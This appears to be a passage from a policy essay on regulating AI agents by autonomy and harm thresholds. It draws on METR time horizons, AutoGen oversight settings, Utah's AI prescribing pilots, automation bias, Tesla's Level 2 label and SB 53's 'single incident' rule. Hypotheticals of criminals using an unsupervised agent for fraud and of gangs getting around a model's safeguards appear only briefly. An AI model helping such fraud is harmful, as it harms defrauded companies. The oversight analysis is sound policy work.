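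Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. It thinks such a rule would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether someone can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if they need fewer approvals, but its finding that experienced users interrupt more often supports the argument. The evidence comes mainly from programming, where a user can test the result and undo a bad change. Monitoring is much less useful for the hotel deposit, which may be gone before anyone stops the agent. Singapore's approach fits both cases better because it allows monitoring for most steps and reserves approval for irreversible ones.

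### Ability and permission

The time horizon, from the evaluator METR, is the best-known measure of what agents can do. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work.

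A 27-hour horizon is measured in human working time, so it doesn't show how long a model works alone. The model may finish much faster than a person, and its user may require it to ask before every command. METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's study found that only one in 1,000 turns in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These two figures are only loosely comparable, because Anthropic measured elapsed time.

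The time horizon is closer to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call goal complexity, which they suggest measuring by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It would make a poor autonomy threshold because, at the reported pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. A fixed limit would soon cover every leading model, including those whose users approve each step. A success rate of 50% is also far too low to show that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

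The exact number is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also held for the 27-hour figure, the real one could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Regulators could rely on the trend much more safely than on a legal limit such as 24 hours.

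Models are also weaker at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent with a long time horizon on programming tasks may therefore still be bad at deciding when to stop and ask.

### Reading the settings in the code

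An inspector can learn some of what an agent is permitted to do by reading its code, without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. In AutoGen, a developer sets how often an agent consults a person by choosing "always", "terminate" or "never". With "terminate", the agent consults the user only about when to stop.

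Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. For impact, they rated what actions the system can take and whether it runs in a protected environment. For oversight, they rated how freely its agents interact, how they involve people, and whether anyone can see what they are doing. Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions because they could run arbitrary code. Seven got the highest rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. Five got the highest rating for all three of actions, human involvement and environment.

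The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The score was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, and that low agreement is a problem for any rule that needs both measures. The setting for human involvement is in the code, but the possible actions also depend on tools that developers add from elsewhere. And if an agent can run any code, someone inspecting it doesn't know whether it will be used to edit a spreadsheet or control a machine.

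Even the setting for human involvement can be misleading. One agent in an application may consult a person while several others don't, and an agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if nobody answers. The method also can't show whether the person understands what the agents are doing. Cihon and colleagues found that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that changing defaults could be a simple way to improve oversight. If a framework's makers set it to ask for approval before running code, many applications might do the same without any new law. But one application consistently overrode a default by running code outside the protected environment, so defaults aren't enough where the harm could be grave.

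### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows one way a government can grade an AI system's permissions. In October 2026, the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and that physicians' oversight loosens in three stages.

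| Patients | What physicians do | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the system issues it | Human in the loop |
| 101 to 500 | Review every prescription afterwards | The system acts first, and a physician can correct mistakes later |
| After 500 | Check a weekly sample | Most prescriptions get no individual review |

The drug list keeps severity low at every stage. It includes only treatments applied to the skin, which rules out isotretinoin, an acne drug that comes in capsules and can cause severe birth defects. The worst likely result of a wrong choice is irritated skin or acne that doesn't clear up. But if the system mistakes another disease for acne, even a harmless cream could delay the treatment the patient needs.

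The stages assume that physicians can check less once they have seen enough good results. Whether 500 patients are enough depends on how rare the errors are. If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. If the system makes a serious error once in every 1,000 patients, there is about a 61% chance that none will occur in the first 500. An error-free run of 500 may be acceptable evidence for creams, but it would be weak evidence for drugs that can kill. The stages also protect people only if bad results stop the system from advancing, even after it reaches 500 patients.

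Utah set longer review stages in an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. The longer stages make sense because mistakes with some of these drugs could do more harm than the wrong acne cream. The acne pilot has lower severity but, in one respect, more autonomy, because Nolla's system makes the first choice of drug, while Doctronic's renews one that a doctor has already chosen.

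The renewal pilot met strong opposition. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledges in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". Results from the first five months were more encouraging. The AI generally agreed with physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but the sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic. Utah has since started an independent review, which would be a better basis for loosening oversight.

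Nolla has less opportunity to game the rules than companies that classify their own systems. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its exemption lasts 12 months and covers only the services in its approved proposal. Nolla can't add a riskier service by describing it as a minor change, because all parties, including the state, must approve every amendment in writing. It also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm that the system's outputs cause. Officials have to negotiate these terms with one company for one narrow use, which they can do for a few medical pilots but not for every office that gives an agent a payment card.

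## How can a system avoid the autonomy threshold without becoming safer?

Utah negotiated the terms of its acne pilot before the system could prescribe anything, but most organisations classify their own systems. Many rules apply less strictly if a person appears to be in charge. An organisation can make a system look less autonomous in four main ways without reducing the danger.

| What the organisation does | When it works | What a regulator could look for |
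|---|---|---|
| Adds nominal human review | The rule counts a person's presence or formal authority, and nobody measures what that person catches | Approvals that take less time than reading the file; reviewers who approve results known to be wrong |
| Classifies the system by its intended use, although it can do more | The class depends on the manual or the stated purpose | An unlisted mode; a setting or small update that removes the human step; logs of the system acting alone |
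| Divides one decision among several components | The rule tests each component separately | A last step that almost always repeats the result of the first |
| Chooses a label that makes the user responsible | The maker's account of the user's role determines the class | Advertising that promises more independence than the manual; users who rarely step in |

Suppose a company's payment agent holds the password to the company's bank account, but its manual says that it only "prepares payments for approval". An inspector who reads the manual will take the agent for a drafting tool, although it could empty the account. Weapons fielded as semi-autonomous can raise the same problem. If the company gives the password only to the person who approves payments, the agent can no longer pay anyone by itself, and the manual becomes accurate.

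Dividing a decision among several programs can also keep each one below the autonomy threshold. A lender might use one program to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, a second to turn the estimate into a grade, and a third to print a refusal for every grade below C. An employee then posts the letter. Each supplier can say that its program only provides information or follows a setting, and the employee can say that she only handles the post. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's top court dealt with a similar division between two companies by considering how strongly the lender relied on the score.

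Under the definition in California's older rules on self-driving cars, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2020) exempted driver-assistance systems only if they could not, "singularly or in combination", keep driving without a person's constant control or active monitoring. A carmaker therefore couldn't avoid the rules by selling steering, braking and navigation as three separate products if together they could drive the car without that supervision.

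### Why reviewers miss errors

Researchers have studied human review much more than the other three methods. They attribute its failures mainly to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. This bias can cause errors of omission, as when a nurse overlooks a dangerous dose because the software gave no warning, and errors of commission, as when she gives a dose because the software recommended it, even though the chart shows it is wrong.

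The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. If a hospital had an inexperienced radiologist check this system, it would have a qualified human in the loop, but she would give the wrong rating in about four out of five cases where the system was wrong.

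The experiment probably overstates the danger in an ordinary hospital, since few hospitals would keep using a product that was wrong 30% of the time. It also doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include that comparison. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

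Small inconveniences can also weaken human review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. An approval screen creates the same problem if "approve" takes one click and "reject" opens a form.

People don't always defer to the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Committing to an answer first may have helped, but the task was too different from reading mammograms to tell. The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission.

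### When review worked

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home because of abuse or neglect. Child welfare staff see the score when they decide which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff overrode many of the program's errors, a finding Green acknowledges in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Without the staff, those errors would have determined which families the county investigated.

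The staff had advantages over the participants in most experiments. They made these decisions for a living, had training and could depart from the score. They also knew the details of the call reporting the child, which the program did not use, so they could notice when a low score didn't fit an alarming call. Someone who sees only the score has nothing to compare it with.

Other research suggests that people show less automation bias when they are experts doing familiar work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found none had experts do tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker effects than the other six. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answers and good reason to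 finish quickly.

A randomised trial in real clinics supports the same conclusion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that researchers who read physicians' notes could guess only slightly better than chance which physicians had received a chatbot's assessment. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the assessment, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a serious mistake in it.

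### Six hundred approvals in a shift

Even a skilled reviewer needs time. If one person must approve 600 decisions in an eight-hour shift without a break, she has 48 seconds for each.

Suppose also that a proper check takes four minutes and a glance takes 20 seconds. She can check 76 files properly if she only glances at the other 524. If 12 of the 600 decisions are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, she will properly check one or two of them. If she catches 90% of the errors in files she checks and 10% in files she glances at, she will catch about 2.4 of the 12, or 20%. A reviewer who can guess which files contain errors will do better. Checking every file properly would take five reviewers.

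According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), researchers disagree about whether time pressure itself makes people defer to machines more. The calculation doesn't depend on the answer, because a reviewer can't catch an error in a document she hasn't had time to read.

A regulator can learn more from which decisions reviewers overrule than from how often they overrule the system. An overrule rate near zero is suspicious, but it could also mean that the system is very accurate. A company could produce a respectable rate by telling reviewers to reject one file in 20, whether or not it contained a mistake. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrule risk-assessment programs that recommend releasing a defendant, and that this has increased detention and widened racial disparities.

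### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

People usually can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to avoid because, read literally, they don't cover decisions in which a human has even a token role. Green thinks stricter policies fail as well, because people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, explanations can make them trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff,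 then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

The second flaw is that oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let an unreliable program make arrests or set sentences may adopt it once a person has the final say, and can then blame that person if something goes wrong. Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the technology companies also blamed the system's users, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but he wasn't the one who chose to buy the system.

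Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval for it. He doesn't want to remove people and let algorithms decide.

His evidence supports the demand for proof more strongly than the broad claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Much of it comes from simulated decisions, and the Allegheny staff and the 2025 survey suggest that experts do better in their own work. But few of the rules that exempt reviewed systems require evidence that the particular reviewers are effective, so an organisation can qualify for an exemption by adding human review that doesn't make its system safer.

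### Tesla and Level 2

A system's autonomy classification can depend on the user's official role, as it does with Tesla's driver-assistance software. SAE International, an engineering body, divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged throughout. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car needs no standby driver within set limits, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

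Tesla classifies the software in its customers' cars as Level 2. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* and the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, show why this classification matters. The mileage figure for permits comes from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

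| Duty | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| California permits | None | Needed for testing with a safety driver, for driverless testing and for commercial use, with 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for light vehicles |
| Safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough | None | Required in California |
| Federal crash report within five days | If someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, and also if a vehicle needs towing |
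| Monthly federal report on lesser crashes | None | If property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and for some smaller crashes |

Suppose a car hits a parked van while its software is driving. The crash causes $8,000 in damage and the van needs towing, but nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys. The manufacturer must report the crash within five days if the system is Level 3, but doesn't have to report it if the system is Level 2. Until 2025, manufacturers also had to report any Level 2 crash in which a vehicle was towed, as ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025) explains.

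The federal order has some protection against gaming. A crash counts if the software was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the system switched itself off at the last moment. A prototype intended to become a Level 3 or higher system already counts as one, even with a safety operator on board.

California's testing rules also apply to cars with safety drivers. A prototype robotaxi with an employee at the wheel can therefore need a permit, while a customer's Level 2 car doesn't, even though in both cases the car is steering and a person is watching. Whether a car needs a permit depends largely on what the finished product is supposed to do.

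In November 2020, Tesla told the California DMV that its "Full Self-Driving" test software couldn't recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things. In December it added that even after full release the system "will continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature, meaning it would still need a driver, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Meanwhile, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was promising much more to investors and the public.

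Records released by the California DMV (2021) describe a call with Tesla that March. Officials asked about Musk's prediction that the cars would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. CJ Moore, a Tesla engineer, told them that the prediction didn't match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. He said the cars would have to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention to move to higher levels. In a follow-up letter, the department noted Tesla's commitment to seek permits before operating anything at Level 3 or above on public roads.

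The California DMV agreed with Tesla that the system was Level 2 after watching demonstrations and consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley, according to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. In one demonstration, the car could not safely complete the whole driving task by itself.

The California DMV later announced that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in Tesla's advertising were misleading, because cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). A judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the department instead gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it avoided suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its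 Californian marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

The decision left the exemption intact. The advertising was misleading because the cars needed a driver, which is also why Tesla didn't need a permit.

Federal safety investigators can act whatever a system's level of autonomy. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's FSD software performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's record of the decision to escalate the case lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that the agency is concerned Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) used partly redacted federal records to report further deaths. The software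 was engaged in those crashes, but that doesn't prove it caused them.

Tesla says its software is far safer than human driving. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading, and criticized gaps in the data that NHTSA collects. The lighter reporting duties for Level 2 make the dispute harder to settle, because outsiders don't get a full count of minor crashes.

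The software in customers' Teslas was still Level 2 in August 2026, although some owners used it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only where its robotaxis operate. In Europe, Tesla has renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

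NHTSA (2026) describes Tesla's robotaxis, by contrast, as having an automated driving system, which means Level 3 or higher. In September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's safety certification the same day (NHTSA, 2026).

On this evidence, the Level 2 label was accurate in 2021, and Tesla didn't avoid the autonomy threshold by lying about what its cars could do. But the label can stay accurate while supervision gets worse. Software that needed help once every 10,000 miles would be far from ready for a higher level by Moore's standard, yet someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have to watch it for about a year to catch one mistake. Few people could stay alert for that long, and the software would still be labeled Level 2 after they stopped paying attention.

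California's definition now gives officials more grounds to classify a car as autonomous. Since April 2026, it has described an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5. To classify a car, the department may use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage. Such evidence could count against a company whose executives promise a driverless car while its lawyers describe driver assistance. But the definition also refers to a vehicle that can operate without a person monitoring it, so Tesla could argue that a car still needing supervision doesn't qualify.

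### When a lower classification is earned

These rules are meant to keep a person in charge, so a company that hires reviewers to get below an autonomy threshold achieves the rule's purpose if the reviewers catch most of the errors. The reviewer with 600 approvals catches about 20%, so she reduces the expected harm by a fifth if all the errors are equally harmful. Under a conjunctive rule, however, hiring her could remove the company's whole duty.

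A lower classification reflects a real fall in risk if fewer errors get through or the remaining ones do less damage. A company could test whether its reviewers catch errors by mixing 100 cases with known errors into their normal work, without telling them which ones and without acting on their decisions in those cases. If they catch 90, their true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%, which is good evidence that the review works. If they catch 20, the system is still close to autonomous in practice.

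The company would also have to give reviewers the conditions that made those results possible, including the same time per case and the same independent information. Refusing should be as easy as approving. The company would need to repeat the test when the software changes, even if it improves, because reviewers who see fewer mistakes may stop looking for them.

Some changes don't depend on anyone's attention. Without the bank password, the payment agent can't pay a fraudster while its supervisor is away. Drivers may not pay attention just because they are told to, so a carmaker could similarly limit its software to roads and speeds where drivers have shown that they can take over in time. The benchmark could be the 99% of drivers that ISO 26262 requires for a C1 rating.

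## How can a harm stay under the severity threshold?

If a rule requires both autonomy and severe harm, a company whose system plainly acts alone can still escape it by showing that the harm the system could do is too small. Severity is open to dispute, even though it looks more clear-cut than autonomy because people can count deaths and dollars. Someone first has to decide which losses to add together, which kinds of harm to include and how much of the damage the system caused. Any of these decisions can lower the total without reducing the danger.

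### Forty frauds

Suppose criminals set an AI agent to work without supervision, and it tricks 40 companies into paying false invoices for $30 million each. The numbers are only an illustration:

40 × $30 million = $1.2 billion

SB 53 covers theft by an unsupervised model, but only if a single incident costs more than $1 billion. If each fraud is a separate incident, each reaches 3% of the threshold, and the developer doesn't have to report any of them as a catastrophe. If the agent had taken the same $1.2 billion from one bank in one transfer, the theft would have exceeded the threshold.

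The act doesn't define "single incident", but American courts have faced a similar question in insurance disputes. *Eott Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance* (California Courts of Appeal, 1996) concerned truck drivers who disabled the meters at a fuel depot and stole diesel 653 times in 11 months. The thefts cost the fuel's owner $1.5 million, or about $2,300 each. Its insurer refused to pay because each theft fell below the policy's $100,000 deductible per "occurrence". The court held that an organised scheme would be one occurrence with one deductible. It let the case continue because the sides still disputed whether there had been a scheme.

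In 2020, by contrast, a federal appeals court applying Florida law counted a series of fuel thefts separately even though they all depended on one mistake, according to Carlton Fields' *Eleventh Circuit Finds Fuel Thefts Separated by “Time and Space”*. A fuel company had programmed its pumps wrongly, and drivers exploited the error for a year. The court treated the thefts as separate because different drivers had stolen from different pumps on different days.

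If one gang gave its agent a list of 40 companies to defraud within a month, the Californian ruling would favour treating the frauds as one incident. The state's criminal law also offers some support, since California Code (2024) lets prosecutors add related thefts together if they come from "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan". Evidence of this can include the same defendants, similar methods, or thefts within 90 days of each other.

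If 40 unrelated gangs found the same way around the model's safeguards, they would have no common plan. The Florida approach would treat the frauds separately, although a lawyer could point out that the Californian court was also willing to group losses with a related cause. Adding up the harm would be especially useful here, because the developer might stop all 40 gangs by fixing one flaw.

The developer would have a good reply in both cases. The insurance court considered what a customer could reasonably expect from an unclear policy, which has little bearing on a law about safety reports. California's legislature revised its rule on adding up thefts in 2024, a year before it passed SB 53, so it knew how to write such a rule but wrote "single incident" instead.

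### Rules that add harms together

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, did not require damage to come from a single incident. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) counts damage from a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Its clause on other crimes doesn't require a single incident either, so the 40 frauds would probably have crossed its $500 million threshold.

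California's environmental rules also add harms together. *Cumulative Impacts*, a definition in the California Code of Regulations, counts a project's effects along with those of closely related past, present and probable future projects. It includes them because "individually minor but collectively significant" projects can do serious damage over time.

A similar rule for AI might add up all the thefts that one model commits in 12 months. The total would pass $1 billion at the 34th, perhaps early enough to prevent the last six. But the rule would have to specify which harms are related. If it included every small mistake, a model with 200 million users would reach $1 billion when each user lost $5, so whether a model crossed the threshold would depend mostly on how many people used it.

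The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes significant effects on fundamental rights, as Emergo by UL notes, and it doesn't require a set amount of damage or a single incident. A developer could not avoid the definition just by showing that the frauds were separate, but it could still argue that their combined effect was not "significant".

### What the total leaves out

Suppose a program wrongly removes 300,000 people from the electoral roll the day before an election. Nobody dies or loses property, so the harm under SB 53 is zero. A legislature could put a price on a lost vote, but then that price would determine whether the harm crosses the $1 billion threshold. At $3,000 per vote the harm is $900 million, and at $3,500 it is $1.05 billion. It is also unclear whether psychological harm counts, because SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury".

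SB 1047 included a clause for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Such a clause can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but developers can't easily tell in advance what it requires.

According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the final amendments narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. For these types, a near miss has a severity of zero, even if only luck prevented a disaster.

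A developer can also dispute how much of the damage its model caused. Suppose the gang could have stolen $22 million from each company without AI. The model then added $8 million per fraud. The total of $320 million would be far below the threshold even if all 40 frauds count as one incident. SB 53 doesn't appear to allow this subtraction, because the whole loss counts once the model has materially contributed to it. The developer would have to argue that $8 million out of $30 million is immaterial, and a court would probably disagree.

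The company might do better by arguing that the gang could have used a rival's model. If three companies sell equally capable models, each can argue that it made no material difference because either of the other two models would have helped. SB 53 rules out this argument for publicly available information, but has no similar provision for help with cyberattacks or theft.

Assessing only the advertised use is another way to find very little harm. A program sold for writing customer-service emails might, at worst, promise a refund by mistake when used that way, but it can also write a convincing false invoice. SB 53's word "foreseeable" should prevent this omission, because a developer can foresee uses it doesn't advertise, such as fraud. Rules that depend on intended purpose, such as the EU's for high-risk systems, are more vulnerable to it.

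Splitting the activity across companies can defeat even a rule that adds harms together. If the gang used three developers' models, each developer would be linked to 13 or 14 frauds worth about $400 million. A company could create the same problem on purpose by selling one model through several subsidiaries, each with its own risk assessment. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies have good commercial reasons to respond to risk-based rules by moving functions across organisational or national boundaries and passing risk on to users. This argument about incentives doesn't show how often companies do so.

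The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies to split up their services to get around its numerical thresholds (Article 13, reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*). The European Commission can demand information from a company it suspects of doing this and regulate it anyway.

### The space just below the line

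With a sharp cut-off, a small change in forecast harm can determine whether a law's duties apply. If those duties cost $5 million a year and begin at a forecast harm of $1 billion, a company that lowers its forecast from $1.01 billion to $990 million saves the whole $5 million, while one that lowers it from $5 billion to $4 billion saves nothing. Companies just above the threshold therefore have the strongest reason to look for a lower forecast.

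Economists have measured this effect best in France, where firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp fall at exactly 50. American firms showed no such bulge.

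In their model, a firm that would ideally employ 52 people compares the profit from three extra workers with the cost of the new duties for all 52. In one example, the duties cost as much as a 1% tax on labour plus a small fixed sum, and firms stay at 49 workers unless they would grow to about 60. From the real distribution of firms, they estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

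A later paper, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), compared the headcounts on firms' tax returns with payroll records and found the spike at 49 only in the tax returns. Employers risk heavy fines for errors in payroll records, but there was no tax penalty for a wrong headcount on a tax return.

Firms of all sizes often reported too many or too few employees, but the share that under-reported jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were more likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, which suggests that compliance depended on the declared number and that under-reporting helped firms avoid the requirement.

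Garicano and colleagues had checked that their results held up when they allowed for some forms of evasion. Still, if many firms that reported 49 employees really had more, the rules may have held back growth less than the researchers estimated. Much of the clustering would also be gaming in the strict sense, since those firms changed the number they reported and little else.

The French case only partly applies to AI. The incentive is the same, and a harm forecast is easier to understate than a headcount because there are no payroll records to check it against. But a regulator is unlikely to see a clear cluster of forecasts just below the threshold. France has thousands of firms near its threshold, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they don't have to publish a single figure for possible damage. Clustering would be easier to detect in training computation and revenue,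 because auditors can check both.

Recent work on AI thresholds offers more predictions than measurements. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) considers rules that a computer can check. It defines "boundary compliance" as a level of risk that is inside the legal limit by only a small margin, and it separates clustering in the measurements from clustering in what firms actually do. Its hypothesis is that more precise rules will increase clustering in the measurements, but will change conduct only if firms use the precision mainly to find out how close to the limit they can get. The French spike was mostly clustering in the measurements.

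*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study a company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it. The first company may drop to the legal minimum if that minimum is lower than the level of safety it would have chosen without regulation. For example, if it would have chosen 6 out of 10, a legal minimum of 5 could bring it down to 5. This theoretical result applies to minimum standards and is not evidence that existing AI laws have had this effect.

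### Honest disagreement

Forecasts can also fall below a threshold without any gaming. Suppose a developer's best guess is that a cyberattack would cost $500 million, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within a factor of three. If the developer's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 26% chance that the attack would cost more than $1 billion. If the developer records only its best guess, the attack seems safely below the $1 billion threshold, even though the full range shows a risk to consider. The range matters more under SB 53, because the law's definition covers a foreseeable and material risk of passing the threshold.

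Experts can also disagree about what a rule's wording means. *AI Act* (2023), from the German initiative appliedAI, classified 106 business systems under drafts of the EU law. It rated 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, while the classification of the other 42 was unclear. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, whereas the European Commission had expected 5–15%.

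In human resources, nine of the ten systems were clearly high-risk, but in accounting and finance the classification of seven of ten was unclear. Many of the difficulties in classifying systems had little to do with predicting damage. For example, it was unclear whether software with a safety-critical function was a "safety component" if a backup would prevent harm when the software failed, and whether national or European definitions of critical infrastructure applied.

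These figures are out of date because the final act has different wording and added the exemptions for systems without a significant risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* also warns that some systems were unclear partly because their descriptions lacked detail. The study measured one project's doubts and didn't ask several experts to rate each system separately. Ball and Watt found wide differences between people's ratings, but those ratings weren't of AI systems.

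In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) tested the final act with 78 employees of one large company, who used an online tool to classify AI systems. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had trouble with particular questions. The term "safety component" still caused problems. Participants were less confident about systems with many functions or unfinished features, which suggests that general-purpose agents would be hard to classify.

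When the tool asked whether a system was intended for a prohibited practice, some participants considered how someone might misuse it, and often misclassified the system as a result. A company that assesses only its system's advertised use makes the opposite mistake. Participants used definitions and examples more than other kinds of help, so the practical examples in the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* may reduce some of this confusion.

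A regulator can't infer gaming from a low rating alone. Honest errors should put some forecasts above a threshold and some below it, whereas gaming would tend to keep them below. If errors were equally likely in either direction, ten forecasts within 10% of a threshold would all fall below it only about once in 1,000 times, so chance would be a poor explanation for that result. But with so few frontier developers, it could take years to collect ten such forecasts.

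For a single company, the history of the estimate is more useful. If an early draft put the possible damage at $1.3 billion and the final version put it at $950 million, the company's records should show what it learned in between. A new test or safeguard could justify the change, but a lawyer's note about the threshold could not. It would also be suspicious if the company gave its insurer a much higher estimate for the same event.

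### The case for a high threshold

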